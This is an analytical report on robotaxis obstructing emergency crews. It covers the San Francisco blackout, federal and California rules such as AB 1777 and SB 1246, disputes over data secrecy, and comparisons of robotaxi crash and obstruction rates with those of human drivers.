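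The city and the DMV also disagreed about how a zone should end. An early draft of California's rules kept a zone in place until the requesting agency cleared it. SFMTA objected that this would create work for busy dispatchers, and wanted the zone to expire after a period set by an official, who could extend it. The DMV accepted the argument, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Automatic expiry prevents forgotten zones from closing streets for days. But if a fire lasts longer than expected and nobody extends the zone, robotaxis may start driving towards the fire again.

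### Grant Avenue, 5:32 p.m.

The city used both the notice and the hotline during the fire in San Francisco's Chinatown, which happened during the blackout. According to SFMTA's timeline, the city sent "avoid the area" messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. At 5:43 dispatchers called Waymo about the car blocking Grant Avenue, probably the one that had held up a fire unit, and at 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold.

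The city sent its first message about as early as it could. If Waymo had met the two-minute limit that California has since introduced, its cars would have received instructions by 5:34, two minutes before the first unit arrived. But at 5:43 a Waymo was blocking a street a few blocks from the fire.

SFMTA does not say when that car entered the area. If it drove in after the message, the geofence failed to keep it out. If it was already there, it may have received an instruction it couldn't follow. A notice can redirect moving cars, but a car waiting at a dark signal for an answer from remote staff still needs a person to deal with it, and Waymo's remote staff had been falling behind since about 5 p.m.

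The dispatcher then called the hotline, which was also overloaded. The notice and the hotline both depended on a company that was struggling to manage its fleet, so they were not separate safeguards. Firefighters at the car might have done better to use its call buttons or push it aside, though the buttons would have reached the same company staff.

### Who should do the work

City officials and Waymo agree that companies rely too much on first responders to remove their cars. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of San Francisco's emergency management department, told the March hearing that her colleagues had become "a default roadside assistance" for robotaxis, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Before the blackout, SFMTA had complained that police and firefighters should not have to be "valets". It reported waits of up to 90 minutes for a company's field staff, even when several cars were obstructing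 an emergency.

First responders will still have to move some cars because they are already at the scene. No field team could have reached the Waymo in Austin as fast as the officer beside it did. But if responders clear every stopped car, the company has little reason to pay for field staff, and the public pays for the work. The fairest division is for responders to move a car only when waiting would endanger someone, and for the company to remove all the others and pay for responders' time when they have to move one.

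The number of staff needed seems manageable. Stopped Waymos needed manual retrieval about 63 times during the blackout. If each retrieval took one person 45 minutes, including travel, and the retrievals were spread over six hours, about eight people could have done them all. More would be needed if the cars stopped at around the same time or gridlock slowed staff down. Supervisors at the hearing also discussed having Waymo pay outside firms such as DoorDash to help with stalled cars. This could put more people near the cars, though they would need training and permission to drive them.

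SFMTA asked the DMV to set a time limit for field teams as well as for phone calls. The limit for field teams would help most with cars that have no steering wheel, because a fast hotline answer is of little use if the tow truck takes an hour and a half.

### Connecting dispatch centres to the fleet

A direct link between a city's dispatch computer and a company's fleet software could replace most of the phone calls. When a dispatcher sent an engine to a fire, the computer could immediately send the address to every robotaxi company. Each company's software could confirm receipt and return the position of each of its cars in the area and whether it was moving, parked or waiting for help. The dispatcher could then mark a stopped car as urgent and return to emergency calls instead of waiting on hold.

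On Grant Avenue, such a link could have shown the dispatcher which car was stuck and moved it to the front of Waymo's queue. It might also have sped up the removal in Dallas, because company staff who already had confirmation of a nearby fire could have released the car without first checking a badge number.

Automatic notices would close more streets, but perhaps not too many. San Francisco's fire department receives 507 calls on an average day. If every call created a zone with a 300-metre radius for an hour, about 21 zones would be active at any time, covering at most 6 square kilometres, or 5% of the city. Many calls are for a single patient in a building and would need only a much smaller zone.

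The link would need strong security, because a forged notice could clear robotaxis out of a district or trap them in one. It would also need a backup connection for power cuts and earthquakes. A notice with the wrong address would reach every fleet at once, so dispatchers would need a quick way to cancel it. Each city would have to connect to several companies, which is a good reason to agree on one national format.

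SFCTA is working with its counterpart in Contra Costa County on a federally funded project to develop shared protocols and tools for major emergencies. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Lurie and Waymo have welcomed a federal bill intended to give cities and robotaxi companies a common framework for coordination.

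## What regulators now require

No single US regulator is in charge of how robotaxis behave in an emergency. NHTSA oversees vehicle design and can order recalls, while each state decides whether driverless cars may use its roads. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars can operate safely on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses companies to carry passengers (Huneycutt, 2026, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*). Cities have little say over the cars, even though they send the ambulances and fire engines.

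### The federal letter of July 2026

On 8 July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to the developers of driverless systems. NHTSA (2026) had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flares, smoke, cones and flashing lights. Morrison called these failures a "functional insufficiency" and said emergency scenes are not rare or extreme "edge cases".

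In safety engineering, a functional insufficiency is a weakness that can cause harm even when no part of the system has broken. A company therefore can't excuse a blocked ambulance by showing that its software followed its design. Morrison was right to reject the label "edge case", which means a situation so unusual that engineers may reasonably leave it until later, because a big city's fire department gets hundreds of calls a day.

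The letter tells developers to prioritize first responders and promises meetings by the end of July. It sets no answer time, error rate or repair deadline. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026), an analysis for the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the letter as a call to action rather than a binding rule. NHTSA does not appear to have published what the developers proposed at the meetings.

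The letter's threat of enforcement rests on NHTSA's existing power over safety defects. A recall can change the software across a fleet, as Waymo's November recall over police hand signals did. But a recall requires a specific defect, which investigators usually find only after something has gone wrong.

On 30 July NHTSA opened a public docket for new guidance on emergency responders, remote assistance and related subjects. The guidance will be its first major guidance for developers since 2017, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*. Companies could ignore it because it is advisory. A national performance standard would bind them, but it is probably some way off because NHTSA is developing it through a three-year, $5 million partnership with an SAE affiliate. On 30 July NHTSA also allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years, although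 firefighters cannot drive these vehicles out of the way.

Representative Kevin Mullin of California has introduced a bill that would turn much of the letter into law. Fischer reports that the bill would require a hotline that answers within 30 seconds, starting 90 days after enactment. Companies would have two minutes to comply with an emergency geofence, which could last up to 72 hours. NHTSA would have two years to set minimum standards for how the cars support responders, and could seek civil penalties from companies that broke the rules.

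### California's rules since July 2026

Mullin's time limits closely match those in California's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), whose emergency duties took effect on 1 July 2026. A company must have a person answer its first responder hotline within 30 seconds, and an official beside a car must be able to reach a person through the car's voice link within the same time. After receiving an emergency geofence, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

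The hotline rule limits the time to an answer and says nothing about how soon the car must move. If Waymo had promptly picked up the 53-minute call it received in the December blackout and then put the dispatcher on hold, it might have met the limit. The law does rule out a receptionist who can only take messages. Whoever answers must know the status of all the company's cars on public roads and be able to immobilise a car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. (The "or" is awkward, because a company might argue that any one of these abilities is enough.)

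The geofence rule has a similar gap. The California DMV's draft regulations went further than the statute, and companies objected. In its statement of reasons, the DMV agreed and changed the text to require only that a company issue a direction to its fleet. The company would not be in breach if a car received the direction but couldn't follow it, perhaps because it was waiting at a dark signal. The DMV's public announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), describes a stricter duty, under which cars already inside the zone must leave, no others may enter, and violations could lead to permit restrictions or suspension. If the two conflict, companies will probably rely on the wording of the regulation.

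AB 1777 includes no fines. The DMV cannot renew a company's permit or expand the conditions in which its cars may drive unless the company certifies that it complies with the hotline, voice link and override rules. That gives a growing company a strong reason to certify, but the DMV needs independent figures to know whether the certification is true.

Police can also issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" for a traffic violation. The officer leaves it in the car with the registration papers, and the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer believed the car posed a clear danger of injury, according to California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Under the statute, the notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe. It also carries no fine, but Philip Koopman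 told ABC7 San Francisco in *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a ticket for a few hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that the result of the ticket is what matters.

Before the DMV adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it had to negotiate the halving of Cruise's fleet in August 2023 instead of ordering it. According to the Assembly's paper, it had acted against just two companies. It can now order a smaller fleet, a smaller area, shorter hours or a human in the car. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports a partial restriction of this kind, which left Waymo free to keep operating on other streets.

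### What companies must report

Until the April regulations, the DMV learned of stopped robotaxis only from social media and the news, according to the Assembly's paper. Companies must now report each "vehicle immobilization", including whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, whether other cars from the same company stopped at the same time, and how many minutes the car stood still. Waymo would not disclose that last figure for the blackout.

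However, the DMV's definition would exclude most of the stops in the blackout. A stop counts only if the car was in an active lane and someone then had to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. At most 63 of the blackout's 1,593 stoppage events would qualify. A car that stood at a junction for an hour and then drove off on remote advice would count as a stoppage event for the CPUC but would not appear in the DMV's figures. The DMV therefore records duration for only a few stops, while the CPUC has a much broader count, and neither dataset alone would have measured the blackout properly.

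Parts of the regulations may also be open to legal challenge. The law blog Inside Global Tech points out that the voice link and the indicator showing when a car is driving itself are vehicle equipment, which federal law may allow only NHTSA to regulate. The hotline and geofence rules govern how a company operates, so they seem less open to challenge. But Fischer reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has asked Congress for a voluntary federal pilot programme that could override state laws.

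### Ten thousand dollars after 30 minutes

AB 1777 does not require a company to send anyone to a stopped car. Conklin (2026), writing on behalf of California's cities, argued in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that this omission justified a second law. The governor signed that law, Senate Bill 1246, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) has the full text.

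| | AB 1777, since July 2026 | SB 1246, from July 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | A person picks up within 30 seconds | Same |
| Emergency geofence | Direct the fleet within two minutes | Also acknowledge the message within two minutes |
| Staff at the scene | No duty | Dispatch a technician immediately |
| Remote staff | No capacity requirement | Able to respond to every request immediately, unless wider telecoms failures cut the car's connection |
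| Many cars failing together | No specific duty | Tell dispatchers at once where the cars are, and send technicians if needed |
| Civil penalties | None | Up to $5,000 per dispatch violation, and up to $10,000 per car that interferes for more than 30 minutes |

City and county lawyers can sue for the penalties, and the money goes to the city or county that brings the case. A court must weigh how severe the violation was and whether it was a repeat, and may consider causes outside the company's control.

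The 30-minute limit starts when an official asks for a technician, so time a crew first spends on hand signals or the car's voice link doesn't count. The blockages in Austin and Dallas were much shorter than 30 minutes, so the penalty would not have applied to them. If the city's 5:28 p.m. call about the car near Natoma Street during the blackout had counted as a request for a technician, Waymo would have had until 5:58 to clear the ambulance's way without a penalty.

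The deadline is therefore far too long to protect a patient. It is better suited to getting companies to hire field staff. San Francisco had complained that the companies' staff were slow to arrive.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. One gave technicians 10 minutes to arrive, according to a California Legislature committee analysis, and an amendment changed this to 20 minutes in at least 90% of cases. The final law leaves arrival times to guidelines that the DMV must adopt by July 2028. The drafts also required one remote worker for every three cars, later relaxed to one for every five. At one to five, a fleet of 4,000 cars would need 800 remote workers on duty, while Waymo had about 70 in early 2026. Most of the 800 would have little to do on an ordinary day. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* criticized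 the bill as rigid, which is a fair description of the staffing ratio. The final version mostly adds to AB 1777, though the think tank had argued that the bill contradicted it.

The law's opening findings declare that anyone who gives a moving car remote input must be in the United States, but the binding section on location has changed and now applies only to remote drivers. Waymo's agents in the Philippines advise the cars without driving them, so the section does not appear to cover these agents.

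The most important part of SB 1246 for emergencies is probably its rule on remote staff, because cars were stuck at dark junctions in December when remote staff didn't answer enough of their requests. A company must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions, but it determines that number in its own planning. The law also excuses slow responses when wider telecoms failures cut a car's connection. A large power cut can cause such failures, so a company might be able to use the exception when the rule is most needed. Cities can't seek the new civil penalties for a breach of this rule, so enforcement depends on the DMV.

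The start date is another weakness. Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, six months before the law takes effect.

### The Public Utilities Commission's open case

The CPUC began a rulemaking on robotaxi passenger service, R.25-08-013, in August 2025. In January 2026, it asked companies and public agencies about the blackout as part of that proceeding. SFMTA (2026) asked the commission in its February filing to require emergency plans, while Waymo saw no issue for the proceeding to address.

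On 4 September Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed a decision that contains no rule on emergency plans. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026) covers exemptions from vehicle rules, the reinstatement of permits, disclosure of where and when the cars can drive, airports, and purpose-built vehicles such as Zoox's. The commission could vote on it from 8 October, and it has no legal effect without that vote. The case stays open, but the proposal lists only one remaining question for this first track, the transport of unaccompanied children.

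San Diego's public transport agency had already protested against Waymo's application to expand, citing the blackout and the risk that stopped cars would block buses and trolleys. CPUC staff approved the expansion on 14 August. They ruled the protest out of scope because the DMV handles road safety and wider policy belongs in R.25-08-013. Three weeks later, Baker's proposal left emergency planning out of that case too.

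In May, CPUC staff asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its incident response teams, changes to its operations and messages to riders, but did not have to show that these measures worked. This is the closest the CPUC has come to reviewing an emergency plan.

### Texas

EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported in June that Texas would require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. The licensing system comes from Senate Bill 2807, which legislators passed in 2025, before the Austin shooting. The law requires a company to get authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department before it runs driverless cars commercially, and to give the state a plan that tells first responders how to deal with the cars. The department can restrict, suspend or revoke the authorisation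 if the cars endanger the public.

Texas does not appear to have set answer times or geofence deadlines like California's, so a plan could include a number for firefighters to call without limiting how long they wait for an answer. Texas has also barred its cities from regulating automated driving since 2017, so Austin can ask for a 1,000-foot geofence but can't fine a company that sets a smaller one.

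### San Francisco's proposed fee

San Francisco has tried for years to influence the state's decisions. It challenged the CPUC's August 2023 approval of Waymo's commercial service, but the approval stood. SFMTA had argued that driverless cars had driven over fire hoses or otherwise impeded responders more than 50 times, and that the commission had imposed no conditions in response. The CPUC had earlier refused to give cities a veto, and Waymo still argues that local control would create a patchwork of rules.

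In July 2026, San Francisco Supervisor Connie Chan proposed charging autonomous vehicle companies when their cars impede an emergency response or cause a false emergency report. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026), the fire department had 31 internal reports of incidents involving autonomous vehicles. In some cases, a Waymo stopped when it detected a siren and ended up nose to nose with the fire engine. The city attorney was drafting the measure, and Chan's office hoped it would take effect later that year. It is unclear whether the Board of Supervisors has voted on it.

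Chan described the charge as a "cost recovery fee", although the headline calls it a fine. A fee is probably easier to defend in court, because a city can recover what it spends without claiming to regulate how the cars drive. Charging only for costs also keeps the sums small, and the fee would not cover the harm to a patient who was waiting for the crew. If each member of a four-person crew costs the city $100 an hour (an invented figure), 40 minutes of their time comes to about $270.

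### China's halt to new permits

China reacted to the Wuhan stoppage far more strongly than California did to the blackout. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that the industry ministry and other agencies stopped issuing new licences for Level 4 vehicles in April. Companies could not add cars or start new test projects, and local governments had to strengthen their safety reviews. The halt also affected Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, whose cars had not stopped in Wuhan.

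This kind of halt caps how many cars can fail together, but it gives careful companies no advantage over careless ones and leaves existing fleets on the road.

It is unclear whether the halt on new permits still stands. Apollo Go has been returning to service in Wuhan, but it was already operating there, so its return doesn't show that the halt has ended. Chinese authorities have also moved towards permanent rules, such as the national standard due in July 2027 and Shanghai's 15-minute limit for reaching an immobilised test car.

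### The case for compulsory exercises

San Francisco's agencies want the state to make companies plan for large emergencies, practise with local responders and expand their plans as their fleets grow. The legal scholars Bryant Walker Smith and Matthew Wansley have made a similar proposal. In a co-written paper dated two months before the blackout, Wansley argued that regulators should find out before an emergency whether companies can meet their obligations. He recommended that companies take part in simulations of several kinds of emergency (quoted in Smart Cities Dive, 2025), and would extend the duty to companies that provide automated driving for private cars.

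A company could run such an exercise without blocking any streets, by sending its remote assistance system simulated requests from several hundred cars while city dispatchers called the hotline and sent geofence messages. Observers would record how long the simulated cars waited and whether anyone answered the dispatchers. In December 2025, the exercise would probably have shown that a surge in requests from the cars also slowed the hotline.

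The exercise has to grow with the fleet because passing it at one size is little evidence that a larger fleet would pass. In the earlier blackout example, 94 agents could keep up with 800 cars, but 1,600 cars would need about 188. A regulator could require a new exercise each time a fleet grew by a quarter. Waymo would then need seven exercises as it grew from 4,000 cars to 20,000, or one every two months until the end of 2027. Requiring an exercise at each doubling would mean only two. A sensible rule would probably fall between these and count each city's cars separately, since a blackout in San Francisco does not affect cars in Phoenix.

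Waymo's objection about the CPUC proceeding is partly right. If road safety is the DMV's responsibility, the DMV is the better agency to run the exercises, and it can already restrict the fleet of a company that performs badly. But this only affects which agency should act. Waymo also pointed to its fixes, but no large power cut has tested them yet, which strengthens the case for an exercise.

The companies' complaint about a patchwork of rules is stronger if every city designs its own exercise. A state could avoid this by setting one format and letting local dispatchers take part. Cost is a fair concern for small companies, and one with 20 cars could reasonably hold a discussion-based tabletop exercise. Confidentiality is harder to resolve. In January 2026 Waymo initially claimed confidentiality for its data on stoppages during the blackout, and it still treats its staffing ratio as secret.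 A regulator could publish waiting times and results without publishing the number of agents.

A company that knows the date of an exercise can put extra people on shift, so some tests should come without notice. Scenario writers may also fail to anticipate the next failure. A simulated blackout would not have uncovered whatever stopped the cars in Wuhan unless it had also cut the link to the central servers.

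### Whether time limits and fines reach the cause

A large enough fine gives a company a reason to find the cheapest way to fix the cause of a problem, whether through better software or more staff. California's penalties look too small for that. The fire department recorded three incidents involving robotaxis in the blackout. If all three had lasted long enough to be penalized, the maximum penalty would have been $30,000. If Waymo had also failed to dispatch technicians to any of the 63 cars that people had to move, it would have owed up to another $315,000, for a total of $345,000. Keeping eight technicians on duty around the clock at an assumed $40 an hour would cost about $2.8 million a year. Because blackouts of that size are rare, a company that considered only the penalties would pay them rather than keep the technicians on duty.

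Permit restrictions are a stronger incentive. If a robotaxi earns $200 a day (another invented figure), halving a fleet of 1,000 for a month would cost the company $3 million in fares.

The two-minute geofence can keep cars away from a fire they would have misjudged, but it doesn't make them better at handling the next one. The 30-second hotline helps with a car that has already stopped. It can also improve the company's support operation, because answering during a blackout requires staff who stay available however many requests the cars send.

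Many of the cars were in the way because they waited in a live lane or junction for a person to answer, and none of these limits changes that behavior. The DMV requires a company to describe how its cars reach a minimal risk condition. Neither AB 1777 nor SB 1246 requires a car to clear the lane while it waits, even when its sensors work and it has room to move.

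## How often it happens and how human drivers compare

Regulators could set penalties and permit conditions more sensibly if they knew how often robotaxis get in the way of emergency crews. Fire departments, city call lines, state and federal agencies and volunteer databases each count a different kind of event, and none publishes the number of emergencies the cars pass without trouble.

### What the records count

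San Francisco's firefighters kept the first substantial record of encounters with driverless cars. They wrote these up as "unusual occurrences", mostly from May 2023, when Cruise and Waymo were putting more cars on the road. By June the department had renamed the reports "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" (Mission Local, 2023). City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), slides dated 7 August, counts about 50 written reports so far that year. It also counts almost 600 unexpected stops since driverless service began, which the city thought was a fraction of the real number. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* reports at least 68 cases of interference in memos released under a public records request.

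Some of the increase in 2023 may have come from firefighters getting used to reporting the problem. In July 2026 the department had 31 internal reports, but the period they cover is unclear, so the lower number is not evidence that the cars have improved.

Each week, Austin city staff compile a public dashboard of autonomous vehicle incidents from other departments' reports and 311 calls. City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* warns that nobody validates the entries, and the dashboard leaves out incidents reported only on social media. Dallas Observer (2026) counted 31 incidents for the year so far, including two in which cars failed to stop for a school bus.

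Robotaxis can also add to crews' work without obstructing them. Austin recorded 99 "sleeper" calls, about passengers who had fallen asleep, in Waymo's first nine months there, or 11 a month, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. Crews had to check on these passengers, though most did not need to go to hospital.

Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but not delays such as an ambulance waiting behind a robotaxi. Federal data therefore omit most of the events in this report's Austin and San Francisco cases, while including many trivial bumps. In 41% of the collisions with vehicles or objects that Waymo reported, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph (1.6 km/h). NHTSA raised the reporting threshold in June 2025, so totals from before and after that date are not comparable.

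Incident databases depend heavily on the press. The AI Incident Database created its entry on the Austin ambulance from four news reports on 18 June 2026, three and a half months after the shooting. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) used that database to calculate a rate of 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles but, as the paper acknowledges, it counted incidents from several jurisdictions and miles only from California. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) put incidents with injury or property damage at 9.4 per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. It estimated the miles from Waymo's total and two figures for Waymo's share of the industry's driving, 49% and 68%, which give an industry total of between 250 million and about 350 million miles by the end of 2025. Neither paper's rates separate obstruction of emergency crews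 from other incidents.

California's stoppage reports should be the most complete source, because they include stops that no resident or firefighter reported, but only a few totals are public, such as Waymo's 1,593 stoppage events during the December blackout.

The counts below come with a figure, such as fleet size, that can be used to calculate a rate. The Austin figures come from Government Technology, which gives Waymo's fleet there as 200 cars.

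| Record | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco firefighters' reports, January to 7 August 2023 | About 50 | One per 2,200 fire department calls |
| San Francisco fire department incidents, 20 December 2025 | 3 | One per 267 calls |
| All reports to San Francisco, 13 December 2025 | 6 | One per 170 robotaxis |
| All reports to San Francisco, 20 December 2025 | 42 | One per 20 robotaxis |
| Waymo crashes in Austin reported to NHTSA, June 2025 to mid-February 2026 | 60 | One per 3.3 cars |

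The 2023 rate is approximate because it uses the fire department's more recent average of 507 calls a day. The rates per robotaxi are based only on Waymo's cars, of which there were about 1,000 in the city on 13 December and 829 in the blackout area a week later.

Fire crews had problems with robotaxis about eight times as often per call on the day of the blackout as in 2023. The department identified only three incidents that day, so the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one in 1,300 calls to one in 90. Even one in 1,300 is higher than the 2023 rate, though the three incidents came from dispatch records and the 50 in 2023 came from firefighters' own reports.

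### What 42 reports can and cannot show

The same agency compiled the 42 reports from the blackout and the six from the previous Saturday, which makes the comparison useful. Most weaknesses in such reports, including residents not bothering to call, affect both days. The sevenfold increase is too large to be an artifact of the data.

The figure of 42 is much less useful as a total count of incidents. According to SFMTA, 32 were reported through 311, seven through 911, three by fire department leaders and three by Muni operators. These add up to 45, presumably because some incidents were reported by more than one route. Seven incidents involved blocked Muni vehicles, but Muni operators reported only three incidents, so the city learned of at least four of the seven only from other people.

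There was one report for every 38 stoppage events that Waymo logged. Many of those stops were short and harmless, so not every unreported stop was a problem the city missed. But SFMTA assumed that as many as 64 stops ended only when a person drove or towed the car away, which is still more than the 42 reports. The share of stops that residents report may fall in a blackout, when phones fail and people have other worries, or rise once stranded taxis are in the news. Nobody can correct for this without the company's own data.

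### The dispute over secrecy

In January 2026, Waymo's Jack Stoddard told the CPUC that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances" during the blackout. He would not give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Waymo published its totals at the end of the month but kept the details confidential.

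San Francisco wants the duration and location of each stop so that its planners can check whether cars tend to stop near fire stations or on bus routes. They could also check whether a company depot is too close to something the city needs in an emergency. SFMTA proposed that city staff and the company review the events together, which would also address Waymo's complaint that raw stoppage counts need expert interpretation.

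Waymo has some legal support for secrecy. In 2022 a Sacramento judge protected Waymo's trade secrets in records that a third party had requested from state regulators. Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) reports that the third party never joined the case to argue for disclosure, which appears to have been a key factor. The order is therefore a weak precedent for a dispute in which a city does argue for disclosure.

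The CPUC has been less protective of ride-hailing companies. It ordered them to publish trip data from their annual reports for 2021 to 2024. According to a CPUC document on the case, Lyft asked for a rehearing, arguing that the commission had already found the data to be a trade secret. SFMTA says such arguments have gone on for more than a decade and wants the commission to settle the question for robotaxis now. In a separate complaint, the service workers' union SEIU asked the CPUC to make Waymo hand over data. Administrative law judge Leah Goldberg did not decide the request in her ruling, but asked Waymo whether it objected to the substance of the request.

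The city has the stronger case on stoppages. A car standing on a public street for 40 minutes is visible to everyone there, and it is hard to see how a competitor would profit from a list of such stops. Waymo's claim is more reasonable for staffing levels or the software's internal estimates. Precise locations and times could also reveal where a passenger was going, but a company could round the location to the nearest block and leave out the trip.

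### The missing denominators

The failure rate of robotaxis in emergencies is the number of failures divided by the number of times a robotaxi came near an emergency vehicle or scene. Miles driven are a poor substitute for counting these encounters because most miles are driven with no emergency nearby.

Waymo (2024) told San Francisco officials that its cars successfully handled "hundreds of interactions" with emergency vehicles and scenes every day. Live in the Future's *Waymo Handles 50,000 Emergency Vehicle Encounters a Week* attributes the much larger figure in its title to a Waymo spokesperson in July 2026 and says it covers California alone. That figure is second-hand, and it is unclear what counts as an encounter, so an ambulance passing on the far side of a divided road might count the same as one stuck behind the car.

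The company's claim that its cars behave appropriately in the overwhelming majority of encounters could be true at very different failure rates. With 50,000 encounters a week, a success rate of 99.9% leaves 50 failures a week, and 99.99% leaves five. Existing public counts aren't enough to tell which rate is closer to the truth. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* cites a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six cases up to March 2026 in which first responders took control of a Waymo. San Francisco alone documented at least four relocations on the night of the blackout.

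NHTSA could demand the missing numbers in a formal investigation, but it had not opened one into emergency scenes by mid-July, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). Ideally, a company would report how many emergency vehicles its cars met and how many they delayed by more than, say, ten seconds, one minute or five minutes.

### What people do

Human drivers also obstruct emergency crews, and Morrison pointed out in the letter that they can be fined or even jailed for it. But firefighters have no form for reporting a nervous driver who freezes in front of the engine, and they usually solve the problem by shouting. San Francisco's robotaxi reports therefore have no human equivalent, and the lack of reports about human drivers should not be counted as zero incidents.

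NHTSA estimated that ambulances were involved in about 4,500 crashes a year in the United States between 1992 and 2011, and that roughly a third of these injured someone. In *Is Use of Warning Lights and Sirens Associated With Increased Risk of Ambulance Crashes?*, Watanabe, Patterson and colleagues (2019) calculated crash rates from a national database of ambulance calls. With lights and sirens on, ambulances had 5.4 crashes per 100,000 trips to a patient and 17.1 per 100,000 trips carrying a patient to hospital. The ambulance driver was at fault in some of these crashes.

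These rates are far below San Francisco's one robotaxi report per 2,200 calls in 2023, but the comparison is unfair to robotaxis because a blocked street is much milder than a crash. Human drivers certainly block ambulances far more often than they hit them. Drivers also have a related duty to slow down or move over for vehicles stopped at the roadside, but when the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety filmed traffic passing such vehicles, about a third of drivers did neither.

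The data on dark signals has the same gap. American crash records can show that a signal wasn't working, but nobody counts how many human drivers cross dead signals safely. Waymo's 7,000 crossings in the blackout are also too few to establish that its cars are safer than human drivers at dark signals. Even if one crossing in 10,000 ended in a crash, an extremely dangerous rate for a junction, there would be about a 50% chance of no crashes in 7,000 crossings.

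Cameras on fire engines could settle much of this. For a few months, analysts could record every vehicle an engine met on a call and note which ones held it up for more than ten seconds. If robotaxis made up 2% of the vehicles and 10% of the blockages, they would be about five times as likely as other vehicles to block an engine. The method needs no data from the companies, and it would compare human drivers and software on the same streets at the same times. The study would also need cameras at closed scenes, where the engine is already parked, to include blockages there.

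### Everyday crashes

The evidence on ordinary crashes is much better, and it favours Waymo. The main peer-reviewed comparison, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises that study. Among the crash types studied, collisions between vehicles at junctions fell most. Kusano and several co-authors work for Waymo, so independent studies matter.

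The biggest obstacle to a fair comparison is that robotaxi companies report scrapes that a human driver would not report to the police. To address this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), started with 977 separate incidents from 2021 to 2024 and removed those that were not crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a human was driving the autonomous vehicle. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of them.

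On that basis, driverless Waymos had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often. The last figure is some evidence against frequent needless stops, because if Waymos often stopped unexpectedly, drivers should hit them from behind more often than they hit other cars.

The team could study only Waymo because no other company published enough mileage. They also warn that reading every description by hand will become impractical as the fleets grow. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also calls for better federal monitoring.

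Insurance claims are a separate source of evidence. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general. Compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

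Waymo's own figures are the most recent, covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its vehicles had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with serious injury or death, the reduction is 95%, or 55 fewer crashes. The human rate for all injuries includes an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police. Without that allowance, it would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The reduction varies by city, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, where the human benchmark is more than three times as high as in Phoenix.

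Waymo's comparison leaves out some of the harm that a badly placed car can do. To match the police data, Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, so it omits a crash between two human drivers who were steering around a robotaxi stopped in a lane. It also excludes freeways, where an unexpected stop is most dangerous. Neither exclusion is likely to reverse a difference this large.

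### What a delay costs

In most emergency calls, a delay of a minute or two does not change the outcome. In 2023 a badly injured pedestrian named Davis died in San Francisco after Cruise cars allegedly held up the ambulance. Cruise denied blocking it, and the fire department said its chief had not attributed the death to the company. Two emergency physicians told Understanding AI that a one-minute delay was unlikely to have mattered for someone with such severe injuries.

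Cardiac arrest is the clearest exception. Larsen, Eisenberg and colleagues (1993), in *Predicting survival from out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, fitted a simple formula to patients in King County, Washington, whose hearts had gone into a rhythm that a defibrillator can treat:

survival = 67% − 2.3% × C − 1.1% × D − 2.1% × A

C, D and A are the minutes from collapse to CPR, to defibrillation and to advanced care such as drugs. If a bystander is already giving CPR, each minute of ambulance delay lowers the chance of survival by 3.2 percentage points. If nobody is, each minute lowers it by 5.5 points, so a two-minute blockage lowers it by 11. Treatment has improved since 1993, but speed matters as much as it did then.

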